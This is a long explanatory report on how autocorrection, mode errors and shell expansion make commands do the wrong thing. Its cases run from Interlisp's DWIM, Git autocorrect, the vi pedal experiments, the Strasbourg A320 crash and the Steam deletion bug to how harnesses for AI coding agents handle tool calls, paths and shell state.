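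In effect, this weighs the inconvenience of a question against the loss from a wrong guess. Some expert users then repeatedly asked for a way to turn off the extra warnings before irreversible actions, and the maintainers gave them one. For those users, a correction could again turn a typing error into an irreversible command without warning.

### Whose mistakes the program knows

The case for DWIM was strongest in the setting where Teitelman built it. He thought people's time was worth more than the computer's, and most corrections were of slips that a bystander could have fixed. He also let users undo individual steps, which makes correction without approval much easier to defend. From 1970, BBN Lisp kept a history of what the user had done, with the information needed to reverse each step. A user could undo the first of five edits and keep the other four, which many editors still can't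 do.

The main complaint was that DWIM suited its author better than anyone else. FOLDOC reports that Teitelman wrote it to fix his own typing errors and that it often made a mess of other people's, so some users said the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". The design gives the complaint some support, since the closeness formula ignores doubled letters, the fault his sticking teletype produced. The parenthesis repair also depended on the keyboard. *Evolution of Lisp* (Steele and Gabriel, 1993) explains that the left parenthesis was above the 8 on the Model 33 teletype, and that DWIM had to change when keyboards that put it above the 9 became common.

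A guess can also go out of date when the software around it changes. In May 1984 a user at Xerox typed `^` at the Interlisp prompt, and the system opened an editor on the word `if`. *DWIM tries to interpret type-in as edit commands* (Xerox PARC, 1984) traces this to old code that looked for editing commands typed in the wrong place. Larry Masinter, who maintained the system, said the guess had been "dubious" even when Interlisp had only one editor and was "downright wrong" for the newer one. He removed it, remarking that DWIM has to keep changing with the rest of the system for its guesses to stay good.

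DWIM sometimes misinterpreted what users had typed on purpose. According to an introduction to Interlisp, if the system doesn't recognise a function with a hyphen in its name, such as `MY-FUNCTION`, it may interpret the name as `MY` minus `FUNCTION` and rewrite the program to match.

The list of names also made DWIM unpredictable. Suppose a user has two functions, `PLOT1` and `PLOT2`, and types `PLOT3` by mistake. If both names are on the list, they match equally well and DWIM makes no correction. But the list drops older entries as new ones arrive. If `PLOT2` has dropped off, `PLOT1` is the only close match, and DWIM runs it. The effect of a misspelled command therefore depends on which names the user has worked with lately, and few users could have said what was on the list.

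### Git's tenth of a second

Git suggests corrections for mistyped command names. If a user types `git pushy`, Git by default runs nothing and prints the most similar command, `push`. The `help.autocorrect` setting lets users have Git run the suggestion instead.

For years, many people who turned the setting on found that Git announced its correction, waited a tenth of a second, and ran it. Chacon, in *Why is Git Autocorrect too fast for Formula One drivers?*, traces this to a discussion among Git's developers in 2008. The first version of the setting was a switch, where 1 meant "on". Junio Hamano, who maintains Git, asked for a number of tenths of a second instead, so that he would have time to cancel. Other Git settings still accept 1 for "on", so people went on typing 1. Their configuration command was valid but didn't mean what they intended, and it gave them only a tenth of a second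 to read the correction, judge it and stop the program.

Scott Chacon, a co-founder of the code-hosting company GitHub, submitted a fix, and since version 2.49 a value of 1 makes Git run the correction at once. Git's documentation lists other values that make it wait longer, ask first, or do nothing. Chacon also tested the matching and found that Git interprets `bass` as `rebase` but has no suggestion for `bassa`. The matching rule is based on how many single-letter changes separate the two words, but a user would have trouble predicting its results.

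A delay of any length is a poor safeguard for an AI agent. Harnesses commonly return a command's output to the model only after the command has finished, so the model would read the warning too late to stop it. A prompt that is answered automatically after a timeout has the same problem. Git's default suits an agent much better. The model reads the suggestion, decides whether `push` is what it wanted, and sends a corrected command, which takes only one more pass through its loop. An agent can't rely on that default, though, because the computer's owner may have changed the setting.

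### Harnesses that repair tool calls

A harness can correct a model's tool calls the way DWIM corrected typed commands. A tool call has to follow a set format, with named fields and matching quotation marks and brackets. When the model gets the format wrong, the harness can return an error or repair the call and run it.

Some repairs are harmless. If a tool expects the number 30 and the model sends "30" in quotation marks, there is only one sensible reading. Adding a missing bracket at the end is riskier, because the model may have reached its length limit partway through the request. Suppose the model was replacing the contents of a file and was cut off halfway through the new text. If the harness adds the missing quotation mark and bracket, the request becomes valid, and running it replaces the whole file with half of the new text. As with `delete *$`, an error would have done no damage.

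Misspelled field names carry a similar risk. A deployment tool might have an optional field, `dry_run`, that makes it show what it would do without doing it. If the model writes `dryrun` and the harness drops unrecognised fields without warning, the tool actually deploys. Correcting the name would be better than dropping the field, and refusing the request would be safer than either.

The question comes up most often in file editing. In a common design, the model sends the existing text and its replacement, and the tool finds the old text in the file and swaps in the new. Models sometimes get a space or an indent wrong, so the tool finds no exact match. Some harnesses then accept a near match so that the model doesn't have to try again.

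The old passage marks a place in the file, but it is also an expected-state argument, since an exact match confirms that the file still contains the text the model read. The looser the match, the less the tool protects against stale information. Suppose the model read the line `retries = 3`, and a colleague has since changed it to `retries = 5`. An exact match would fail and reveal the change. But the two lines differ in only one of eleven characters, so they are 91% alike by DWIM's formula, and a tool with DWIM's 70% threshold would overwrite the colleague's edit.

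Extra spaces at the end of a line rarely matter, but in Python the spaces at the start determine which block a line belongs to. A tool that ignores indentation may find the right words in the wrong block. A reasonable compromise is to ignore only differences that cannot change the meaning in that kind of file, to refuse when more than one passage fits, as DWIM did with `CONZ`, and to show the model the lines that changed.

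Durham and colleagues' figures don't indicate how often such repairs go wrong for language models, which make different mistakes from people typing. A model is more likely to invent a plausible field name, which may be spelled very differently from the right name or much like a wrong one. Harness developers could still use the same method. They would log each malformed request and the proposed repair, ask the model to confirm the repair, and count how often it declines.

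The argument for repairing tool calls is also weaker than the one for DWIM was, because a rejected command is much less trouble for a model than for a person. Repair makes most sense for models that keep failing at a particular format even after seeing the error, but a better format might help those models more.

### "Do what I mean and check"

The phrase "do what I mean" also appears in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The alignment writer Seth Herd uses "do what I mean and check" for an AI system whose central goal is to follow instructions as the person giving them intended, and which checks its understanding with that person before it acts on anything important.

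This "do what I mean" is more ambitious than Teitelman's. DWIM aimed to fix errors that a programmer could spot without knowing the program's purpose. A language model can take the purpose into account, and it has to interpret every instruction, including those that contain no error, so it guesses in cases DWIM could not reach. Like DWIM, it will sometimes reinterpret an instruction that was fine.

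The check is meant to catch those mistakes, and it can run without a command failing first. DWIM's CAUTIOUS mode was a check of a kind, but it ran only after an error and treated no answer as approval. An agent that is about to delete a folder should ask before it runs the command, and should treat no answer as a no.

The content of the question matters at least as much. Suppose the agent is in `release` but thinks it is in `site`. If it asks, "Shall I delete the scratch files in `build`?", the user will say yes, because that is what they asked for, and the agent will delete the product. The question described the agent's intention, which was never in doubt. To be useful, the question has to describe what the command would do, using facts that the harness has just read from the machine, such as the full path `/home/ana/release/build` and the names and dates of the files in it. The user might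 then notice that these are the wrong files. If the harness shows the agent the same facts, the agent may notice first and not need to ask.

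## Experiments and accident reports on people who misread a tool's mode

The RdMail log could not be used to count valid commands that did the wrong thing. Psychologists have studied one group of these, the mode errors that Norman described. Course slides from Georgia Tech (2007) give the example of someone deleting a file while in the wrong directory, which is very close to the `rm` example.

### Norman's collection of slips

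For his 1981 paper, Norman examined roughly 1,000 slips, 200 of them from his own collection. The largest group of mode errors in that collection involved computers. People typed one text editor's end-of-text symbol while using another program, or tried to delete a file with the editor's command for deleting a line.

Norman's worst case came from an experimental text editor with separate modes for text and commands. A user who tried to type the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and couldn't undo the damage. Norman doesn't name the editor, but the story fits Bravo, an editor from Xerox PARC in which all four keystrokes were valid. In Bravo's command mode, `e` selected everything, `d` deleted the selection and `i` started an insertion, so the editor then inserted the `t` as text. Undo reversed only the latest change, which was the `t`.

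A collection like this can't show how often slips happen, because it includes only the ones somebody noticed. According to Norman, people notice a slip only if a mental process compares what they expected with what happened and finds a difference. One woman poured orange juice into her coffee mug, drank it, and realized her mistake only when she wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice. A mistaken `rm` command that prints nothing leaves even less evidence of the mistake.

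In *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), Norman turned this work into advice for designers. According to the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, his rules include making the state of the system clearly available to the user, ideally in an unambiguous form, and making the system insensitive to the errors people will still make.

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Apple, argued in 1981 for getting rid of modes. In an editor without modes, typing a letter always inserts that letter, and commands have their own keys or menus. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, doubted that designers could remove every mode. Even on the Apple Macintosh, which people called modeless, typing could rename a file if one was selected but usually did little otherwise. Sellen and her colleagues thought "modeless"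 often described a system whose modes were easy to see and leave.

Software can also try to guess the mode. *Dealing with Input Mode Confusion During Dual-Language Keyboard Use* (2021) describes a tool that detects when someone is typing Greek with the keyboard set to English, or the reverse. Guessing is promising here because words typed in the wrong layout usually come out as gibberish, whereas a command typed in the wrong directory looks normal.

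### Sounds, a pink screen and a pedal

The psychologist Andrew Monk tested sound as a way to signal a system's mode because people don't always look at the screen. In his 1986 experiment, each keystroke made a sound that depended on the mode. Sellen and colleagues report that this reduced mode errors by a third. But the user hears the sound only after pressing the key, so it can prevent a second wrong keystroke but not the first.

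Sellen and colleagues looked for signals that people could use before they acted. They built a simplified version of vi, a Unix text editor with a reputation for causing mode errors. The keys `h`, `j`, `k` and `l` move the cursor in vi's navigation mode but type letters in insert mode.

The participants were 12 experienced vi users and 12 people who had never used vi. Each worked through passages of about 190 words, 75 of them in capitals, and had to insert "errorerror" after every capitalized word. Every three to six seconds, another computer beeped and showed a digit, and the participant had to click the matching button. These interruptions gave people many chances to lose track of the mode.

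Everyone did the task under four conditions. They switched modes either with the keyboard, pressing `i` to start inserting and Escape to stop, or with a piano's sustain pedal, which they held down while inserting text. With each method, the whole screen either turned dark pink during insert mode or stayed white.

The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors, but the pedal seems to have helped more. The choice between keyboard and pedal accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the number of errors, depending on how the researchers counted them, and the colour accounted for 4% to 5%. People using the pedal also finished sooner and returned to editing faster after an interruption, while the colour made no significant difference to either time. The colour gave the experienced users no further benefit when they had the pedal.

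Sellen and colleagues warn that such comparisons depend on the versions tested, and a flashing screen might have worked better. Still, a screen that turns entirely pink is hard to miss, and most programs show their mode with something much smaller.

Experienced users made more mode errors on average than beginners, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of the experienced users said they were used to keeping track of the mode in their heads. The researchers suggest that experts can tolerate more errors because they fix them quickly.

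### Why holding the pedal helped

The pedal used the foot, which was otherwise idle, while the pink screen competed with the text for the user's visual attention. People can also ignore a colour more easily than pressure on their own foot. But Sellen and colleagues thought the pedal worked better mainly because the user had to keep holding it down to stay in insert mode, which makes it difficult to be in that mode without knowing it.

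To test this, they gave 15 experienced vi users a third device, a latching pedal. One press started insert mode and another ended it. The users pressed it with the same foot but didn't have to hold it down.

| Control | To start inserting | To stop | An extra press to make sure insert mode is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Press `i` | Press Escape | Harmless |
| Held pedal | Press and hold | Release | Not needed |
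| Latching pedal | Press | Press again | Turns insert mode on |

Participants again made the fewest errors with the held pedal. By the stricter of the two counts, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard, so the benefit did not come merely from using a foot. Eleven of the 15 participants preferred the held pedal.

The last column of the table suggests a complication. Experienced users often pressed Escape when they weren't sure of the mode. In insert mode, Escape returns the editor to navigation mode, and in navigation mode it only beeps, so the user ends up in navigation mode either way. Escape is an idempotent command, like "Set the count to 12". The latching pedal is a toggle, so the effect of a press depends on the current mode, and a user who isn't sure of the mode can't safely press it or leave it alone.

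The latching pedal therefore removed the constant pressure and also made the effect of every press depend on hidden state. The keyboard had separate keys for starting and stopping but did no better on the stricter count, so toggling probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The held pedal also led to timing errors. The 15 participants pressed or released it slightly too early or too late as they typed a total of 18 times, compared with twice for the latching pedal. The researchers counted these errors separately because the participants evidently knew the mode and had only mistimed the change.

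Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, used the term "quasimode" for a state that lasts only while the user holds it. OSnews' *Mode error* gives his method of dragging with the mouse button down as an example. The Shift key also creates a quasimode, while Caps Lock creates an ordinary mode. Sellen and colleagues expected latching controls such as Caps Lock to cause more errors than held ones, and said this matched their everyday experience.

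### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, 87 of the 96 people on board died.

The Airbus A320's autopilot let pilots set a descent as either an angle or a rate. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* explains what the same digits meant in each mode.

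| Autopilot mode | Meaning of "-3.3" | Rate of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | 3.3 degrees downward | About 800 feet per minute |
| Vertical speed | 3,300 feet per minute downward | 3,300 feet per minute |

RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* notes that a toggle changed the autopilot's mode. Aviation Safety Network presents as fact the usual explanation that the crew were trying to set an angle of 3.3 degrees and didn't notice that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode.

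The French commission of investigation was less certain, and kept several explanations open in its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). One was that the crew had given an unintended command because they were wrong about the autopilot's vertical mode, and the commission considered several variations of this. It also did not rule out a fault in the autopilot's control panel, such as a defective mode button or a corrupted value, but called this "very improbable".

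Adenot and Nehme's *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis* includes a version of the crew's error in which the captain forgot to change the mode, which fits Norman's definition of a mode error. In another version, the captain meant to stay in vertical speed mode but automatically dialled 3.3, the figure from the approach briefing. That would not be a mode error, because the captain would have known the mode and entered the wrong number for it.

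The Commission of Investigation was much firmer about what happened next. It held that, under every explanation it kept, the accident was possible only because the crew failed to notice that the descent was wrong. The aircraft was descending at four times the reference rate, with its nose abnormally low and its speed increasing. Nobody established that a mode error occurred, so the crash is weak evidence that mode errors kill people. It is better evidence that displaying a problem isn't enough to make a crew notice it, because this crew had signs of the problem in front of them.

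Within a month of the crash, the French civil aviation authority had warned airlines that crews could confuse the two modes, without waiting for a definite cause. Airbus later changed the panel to show vertical speed as a four-digit number, so that 3,300 feet per minute no longer looks like 3.3 degrees. Pilots can now tell the mode from the number itself, which they have to look at anyway.

Both Strasbourg pilots were fairly new to the A320. The captain had 162 hours on it and the co-pilot 61. But more experienced pilots lose track of modes too. In a 1994 study, Nadine Sarter and David Woods observed 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Most of the pilots' difficulties with the automation came from losing track of the active mode or not fully understanding how the modes worked. An autopilot can also change modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude,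 so pilots can't always know the mode just by remembering their own commands.

### What applies to agents

The size of the effects in these experiments can't be carried over to language models, because an agent doesn't press anything with a foot or have visual attention for text and colour to compete for. Nobody knows whether an interruption makes a model lose track of a mode, as a beeping computer can make a person do.

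The problem with toggles does apply to agents, because it comes from logic rather than psychology. If an agent isn't sure whether a deployment tool is in test mode, a command that switches between test and live mode is dangerous, while "set the mode to test" is safe to send at any time. Numbers without units are a problem for agents too. A tool that reads `timeout=30` as seconds in one configuration and minutes in another has the same fault as the Strasbourg panel, and including the unit, as in `timeout=30s`, would fix it.

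An agent can't glance at a display of the current directory the way a person at a terminal can. The directory the harness reported earlier may be out of date, and the model can overlook a line of text, as people overlooked a pink screen.

The timing of feedback matters more for an agent than for a typist. Someone typing in the wrong vi mode may see the text change unexpectedly after one keystroke and stop. An agent usually sees nothing until the whole command has finished, so a harness that shows the current directory only in the output of `rm -rf build` shows it too late. To be useful, the directory has to appear with the previous command's result.

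A command that specifies its own mode is the closest equivalent to a held pedal. When a tool call includes the working directory, the harness can run that command there and let the setting lapse afterwards, which makes the setting a quasimode. People would find this tedious, and the pedal appealed partly because it took so little effort. A model needs little extra effort to do it. If a full path adds 10 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), 300 commands add 3,000 tokens, which is less than the output of some single commands.

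The comparison holds only if the stated mode controls what happens. The pedal worked because pressing it put the editor into insert mode. If an agent writes "working in `site`" in a comment while the shell is in `release`, the command still runs in `release`. The harness has to run the command in the stated place or refuse to run it.

Stating the mode can also become a habit. An agent that chose the wrong folder early on may write the same wrong path in every command, just as the captain may have dialled a number from the briefing. An expected-state argument can catch that error if it sets a condition on the files themselves, such as that the folder contains only files a compiler can recreate.

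## How a shell gives one command several meanings

A shell rewrites each line before running it. It fills in variables, replaces patterns such as `*` with the names of matching files, and passes the result to a program, which never receives the original line. `rm` gets the same input whether an agent typed a folder's name or a variable containing it.

Most programming languages evaluate an expression from the values of its parts. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) explains that the shell mostly treats a command as text and substitutes other text into it. This keeps commands short but also makes it easy to give a program too many or too few arguments.

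### The order of rewriting

Suppose an agent has to delete the text files in the folder `/home/ana/old site`. The shell's working directory is `/home/ana`, and the variable `D` contains `old site`. The agent runs `rm -rf ~/$D/*.txt`, where `~` stands for Ana's home directory. The shell rewrites this command before running it, and the Open Group's POSIX standard divides the rewriting into four stages.

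| Stage | What the shell does | The path after this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills in `~`, variables, arithmetic, and the output of commands written as `$(...)` | `/home/ana/old site/*.txt`, still one argument |
| 2 | Splits the filled-in text at spaces, tabs and line breaks | `/home/ana/old` and `site/*.txt` |
| 3 | Replaces patterns with the names of matching files | `/home/ana/old`, `site/a.txt` and `site/b.txt` |
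| 4 | Removes quotation marks | No change |

`rm` then deletes all of `/home/ana/old`, if it exists, and the text files in `site`, but not the files the agent wanted to delete.

Stage 2 skips anything in quotation marks, so `~/"$D"/*.txt` would have worked. The `~` and the `*` need to be outside the quotation marks, because the shell treats both as ordinary characters inside them.

This order varies between shells. The shell zsh, the default on Macs, normally doesn't split the values of variables, so the agent's original command would have deleted the right files on a Mac and the wrong ones on most Linux servers. Bash, a common shell on Linux, has an extra stage at the start, where it expands braces before filling in variables, according to GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*. `touch log{1..3}` creates three files, but if `N` is 3, `touch log{1..$N}` creates a single file called `log{1..3}`.

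### Four worked examples

The commands below illustrate how shells behave, and several of them would destroy a user's files. In each case, Ana's home directory is `/home/ana`.

| What the agent writes | Hidden state | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -r ~` | `HOME` is `/home/ana` | `rm -r /home/ana` |
| `rm -r "~"` | `HOME` is `/home/ana` | `rm -r ~`, where `~` is now an ordinary file name |
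| `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` | `DIR` is `/home/ana/site/build` | `rm -rf /home/ana/site/build/a.o /home/ana/site/build/b.o` |
| `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` | `DIR` has no value | `rm -rf /bin /boot /etc /home` and so on |
| `mv a b` | What `b` is | `mv a b` |
| `HOME=/tmp/x rm -rf $HOME` | `HOME` was `/home/ana` | `rm -rf /home/ana` |

Putting `~` in quotation marks can lead an agent to delete a home directory. If an agent runs `mkdir -p "~/backup"`, the quotation marks stop the shell from replacing `~` with the home directory's path, so the command creates a folder named `~` in the current directory. The agent may later notice this stray folder and try to remove it with `rm -r ~`. Without quotation marks, the shell does replace `~`, and the command deletes the user's home directory. Writing `"$HOME/backup"` would have avoided the problem because the shell fills in variables inside double quotation marks. The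 harness's file tools may add to the confusion because paths sent to them usually don't pass through a shell, so `~` works only if the tool's developer added support for it.

In `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, if `DIR` has no value, the pattern becomes `/*`, which matches nearly everything at the top of the file system. Current versions of `rm` refuse to delete the root directory itself, but that safeguard doesn't help here, because the shell replaces the pattern with the names of the folders inside the root directory before `rm` runs.

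The shell passes `mv a b` to the program unchanged. If `b` is an existing directory, `mv` moves `a` into it; otherwise, it renames `a` to `b`. Even a reviewer who could see the command after shell expansion would not know which it will do without checking the disk. The Open Group's *mv* describes both cases.

| What `b` is | Result of `mv a b` |
|---|---|
| Nothing of that name | `a` is now called `b` |
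| A file | `a` replaces `b`, and the old contents are lost |
| A folder | `a` is now at `b/a` |
| A link to a folder | `a` is now inside the linked folder |

If the user doesn't have permission to write to `b`, `mv` prompts for confirmation before replacing it, but only when its input comes from a terminal. Many harnesses run commands without a terminal, so the same command can prompt Ana but replace the file without prompting when her agent runs it. With the `-i` option, `mv` prompts in every case. If no answer arrives, `mv` leaves the file where it is, but the standard still defines this as success, with an exit status of zero. An agent that checks only the exit status would conclude that it had moved the file.

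The last command deletes Ana's real home directory, though it appears to set `HOME` to a temporary folder and then delete that folder. The shell replaces `$HOME` with its old value before applying the assignment. It then starts `rm` with the new value in its environment, but `rm` doesn't use that value.

The shell works out the command's name before it handles an assignment at the front of the command, because the kind of command determines how long the assignment lasts. For an ordinary program such as `rm`, the assignment affects only that program. For a few commands built into the shell, such as `export`, it stays in force afterwards. For functions, the standard doesn't specify how long it lasts, and Greenberg and Blatt found that shells differ.

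### Aliases, search paths, languages and links

An alias takes effect before any of the four stages. If Ana's startup file aliases `rm` to `rm -i`, the command prompts for confirmation before each deletion in her terminal, but not in a script, because the script runs in a separate shell that doesn't inherit her aliases.

A command name without a slash can refer to a function, a built-in command, or the first matching program on the search path. The shell may cache a program's location, so it can keep running an old version after someone installs a new one in an earlier folder on the path.

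The language settings determine which letters the pattern `[a-z]` covers. Under some settings, `rm [a-z]*` can also delete files whose names begin with a capital letter.

Symbolic links make "the folder above" ambiguous. Suppose `site/build` is a link to `/data/build`, and the agent runs `cd build` from `site`. The shell records the path the agent used, so `cd ..` goes back to `site`. But from the same place, `rm ../notes` deletes `/data/notes`, because `rm` uses the folder's actual location on the disk.

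### The Steam deletion

A variable with no value caused Steam, Valve's video game launcher, to delete a user's files long before agents were doing so. A Linux user called keyvin reported the problem on GitHub on 14 January 2015. According to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024), keyvin had moved Steam's folder to a drive under `/media` and put a symbolic link in its old place. Steam failed to start, crashed, and tried to reinstall itself. By then it had deleted everything keyvin's account owned, from the root directory down.

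bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* quotes the report. The deleted files included those on a 3-terabyte external drive that held the backups. Most of what mattered was also in the cloud, so keyvin called it "a huge hassle, but it is not a disaster". File permissions would have protected the operating system's own files, but they gave no protection to the user's.

GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) reproduced the faulty lines from a script called `steam.sh`. The command `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` appeared below a programmer's comment, `# Scary!`. `STEAMROOT` was supposed to contain the location of Steam's folder, but the script didn't check that it did. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* quotes a GitHub commenter who pointed out that if the variable was empty, the line became `rm -rf "/"*`.

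The programmer had put the quotation marks in the right place. The marks would have stopped the shell from splitting a path that contains a space, like `old site`, but they don't protect against an empty value.

It was less clear at the time what had emptied the variable. Users who complained had moved Steam's folders or started the script with its `--reset` option, according to CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files on your PC*. Virtual Curiosities points to the script's "zeroth argument", the name under which the shell had started it. TweakTown reported that Valve told the press the bug had affected a "handful of users". The line presumably worked for people who had left the folder in its usual place, which would explain how it reached the public.

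In the original report, keyvin argued that Steam should have shown an error when it couldn't find its folder, instead of acting on some other location. A Lisp programmer could have made the same complaint about DWIM, but the Steam script had no code for guessing what anyone meant. The shell substitutes an empty string by default when a variable has no value, so the command was still valid even though the folder's path was missing.

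### How far shells agree

Some of these surprises might come from shells that don't follow the standard. To find out how common that is, Greenberg and Blatt translated the standard's rules into a formal definition that also runs as a working shell, called Smoosh. Each rule takes the shell's state and the rest of the command, and gives the next state. The state has to include the variables, functions, aliases, options, language settings, current directory, background jobs and last exit status, which is a fairly complete list of the hidden state a shell can hold, not counting files.

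They compared Smoosh with seven other shells, using the official POSIX test suite and a set of their own, which often tests obscure cases.

| Shell | Failed, of 418 official tests | Failed, of Greenberg and Blatt's 161 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Smoosh | 0 | 0 |
| bash | 4 | 30 |
| dash | 20 | 42 |
| yash | 22 | 43 |
| ksh | 23 | 41 |
| mksh | 35 | 34 |
| zsh | Could not run them | 52 |
| OSH | Could not run them | 77 |

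The figures for bash and yash come from a strict mode that follows the standard more closely. In its usual mode, bash failed 8 of the official tests. Greenberg and Blatt admit that their tests are occasionally too demanding about exit statuses. The shells were the versions in Debian 9, a Linux release from 2017, so newer ones may do better. The official suite also had ten bugs, which its maintainers confirmed.

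Shells can also differ without violating the standard, which uses the word "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times in its sections on the shell. For example, the standard doesn't settle whether a function can end a loop that called it. In most of the shells it can't, but in zsh and the old version of bash that came with Macs it can. A script that stops after one item on a Mac laptop may therefore process every item on a server.

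In the official results, even mksh passed about 92% of the tests, which is reassuring for everyday commands. But better agreement between shells would not have prevented the Steam deletion. The standard requires an empty value to disappear and `/*` to match the top-level folders, so every conforming shell would have run that line the same way. Shells have to keep this behaviour because decades of scripts depend on it.

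Greenberg and Blatt also built a tool that displays each step of the rewriting on a simulated machine, though it can't run outside programs. An agent can get part of the same benefit from an ordinary shell by first running `printf '%s\n' "$DIR"/*`, which prints the names that `rm` would receive, one per line. The shell's tracing option, `set -x`, is less useful for this because it prints the rewritten command immediately before running it, so the agent would see the trace after the deletion.

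### Safer forms and their gaps

Shells and file commands already offer more explicit forms. Each one removes a particular kind of ambiguity.

| Form | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| `set -u` | Use of a variable that nobody has set | A variable that is set but empty, or has the wrong value |
| `"${DIR:?}"` | Use of a variable that is unset or empty | A wrong value, such as `/home/ana` |
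| `set -e` | Carrying on after a command fails | Many failures in conditions, and commands that succeed at the wrong thing |
| `rm -- *` | Reading a file called `-rf` as options | Deleting the wrong files |
| `mv -T a b` (GNU only) | Moving `a` into a folder called `b` | Replacing a file called `b` |
| `mv a b/`, where `a` is a file | Renaming `a` to `b`, or replacing a file called `b` | Replacing an older `a` inside the folder |
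| `set -C` | Overwriting an existing file with `>` | Overwriting it with `mv`, `cp` or another program |
| An absolute path | Dependence on the current directory | Links, and a path that is wrong to begin with |

Scripts often set a variable to the output of another command. If that command fails without printing anything, the variable is empty but still set. If this happened to `STEAMROOT`, `set -u` would not have stopped the deletion, because it only catches unset variables, but `"${STEAMROOT:?}"` would have, because it also catches empty ones.

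`set -e`, which makes a shell exit when a command fails, has exceptions that can lead a script to report success after a failure. In an example from The Open Group, a function called `start` launches a server and then prints that the server has started. A script turns on `set -e` and runs `start || echo >&2 some_server failed`, which is meant to print "some_server failed" if the function fails. But `set -e` has no effect on a command to the left of `||`, including everything inside the function. If the server fails, the function continues, prints "some_server started successfully" and returns an exit status of zero. An agent that read this output could reasonably move on to the next step.

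After `set -C`, `>` writes a file only if it doesn't exist yet, so `set -C` works like an expected-state argument. The shell checks for an existing file and creates the new one in one atomic step.

The `set` options are normally off, and whether they are on is hidden state, so nobody can tell from `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` whether `set -u` is in force. The `:?` in `"${DIR:?}"` is part of the command, so it works in any standard shell and a reviewer can see it. This makes it the better choice for an agent, even though the agent has to write it every time.

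The shell's behavior after the error also varies. Suppose an agent sends two lines, `cd "${DIR:?}"` and then `rm -rf *`, and `DIR` is empty. A shell running a script prints an error and stops. An interactive shell, the kind a person types into, abandons only the first line and runs the second in the directory it was already in. Joining the two commands with `&&` on one line ensures that, in both kinds of shell, the deletion runs only if the `cd` succeeds.

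### A fresh shell or a lasting one

Variables, options and the current directory belong to a running shell, so how long they last depends on whether the harness starts a fresh shell for every tool call or keeps one running. In the example below, the agent always wants to delete the scratch files in `site/build`, and a fresh shell starts in `/home/ana/site`.

| Earlier call | Later call | With fresh shells | With one lasting shell |
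|---|---|---|---|
| `export DIR=/home/ana/site/build` | `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` | Deletes every file the account is able to delete | Deletes the scratch files |
| `cd /home/ana/release` | `rm -rf build` | Deletes the scratch files | Deletes the product |

A lost `export` usually does less damage than a lost `cd`. Most programs report an error when an argument is missing, and they tend to do so soon after the mistake. A lost `cd` can go unnoticed for much longer, because commands such as `ls` work in any directory and the agent may not look closely at what they list. If a persistent shell crashes, the harness may also replace it with a new one without warning.

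With fresh shells, the agent can set a variable and use it in the same call. For example, `DIR=/home/ana/site/build; rm -rf "$DIR"/*` empties the right folder. Without the semicolon, the assignment applies only to `rm`, as in the `HOME` example, and the shell fills in the old value of `DIR`. If there is no old value, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`.

The harness could reduce this risk by running `set -u` at the start of every fresh shell. Using a variable whose `export` was lost would then produce an error message, which the agent can act on, instead of an empty string. The setting may break startup files that rely on unset variables, so a developer would have to test it with the agent's tools.

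### Full paths, familiar habits and visible files

In January 2025, Anthropic explained that the coding agent's absolute-path rule, meant to prevent mistakes with relative paths, applied to its editing tool. The developers had built the agent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Under the rule, a path given to the tool refers to the same file whether the shell is fresh or has been running for hours.

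The rule covered only half of the agent's interface. The agent also had a shell tool, which took only the text of a command, and the model could still write relative paths there. The published scores are for the whole agent, so they don't show how much the rule contributed.

Roman and Roman (2026) defend the persistent shell in *Orchestral AI*. Their software for building agents can keep the working directory and variables from one call to the next. They argue that models have learned about command lines from records of people using them, and that people type `cd` once and rely on it afterwards. A tool that works the same way should therefore suit the model better. They call this idea "LLM-UX", meaning the user experience from the model's point of view.

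If a model writes commands that rely on an earlier `cd` still being in effect, they run in the wrong directory in a fresh shell. A person at a terminal usually sees the current directory next to the cursor, which makes relying on an earlier `cd` fairly safe. Orchestral keeps the shell's state in fields that the model can't see, so the model lacks that safeguard. Roman and Roman say that their approach improves reliability, but they give no figures. Persistence is also optional in their software, so a model can't rely on it even there. Bin and colleagues list robustness to interface changes as an open question for agents of this kind.

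Orchestral's file editor rejects an edit to a file that the agent hasn't read, or that has changed since the agent read it, and prompts the model to read the file again. The shell has no such check, so an agent could still overwrite the same file with a command.

Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) propose in *CLI-Anything* to keep the state but store it outside the running program. They build command-line versions of desktop applications, such as the 3D design program Blender, for agents to use. They accept that long tasks need continuity, because an agent may open a project, change it, look at the result and go back a step. Their tools therefore save the project, session and history of changes in files that an agent can inspect. The agent can check the current status, try a command without making the change, or undo a change. A lock on the session file is meant to stop two programs from writing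 to it at once.

A harness could similarly keep a shell's working directory and the agent's variables in a small file, load that file at the start of each call, and print its contents with each result. The directory and variables would then survive a crash, and the model's context would include the directory before it wrote the next command.

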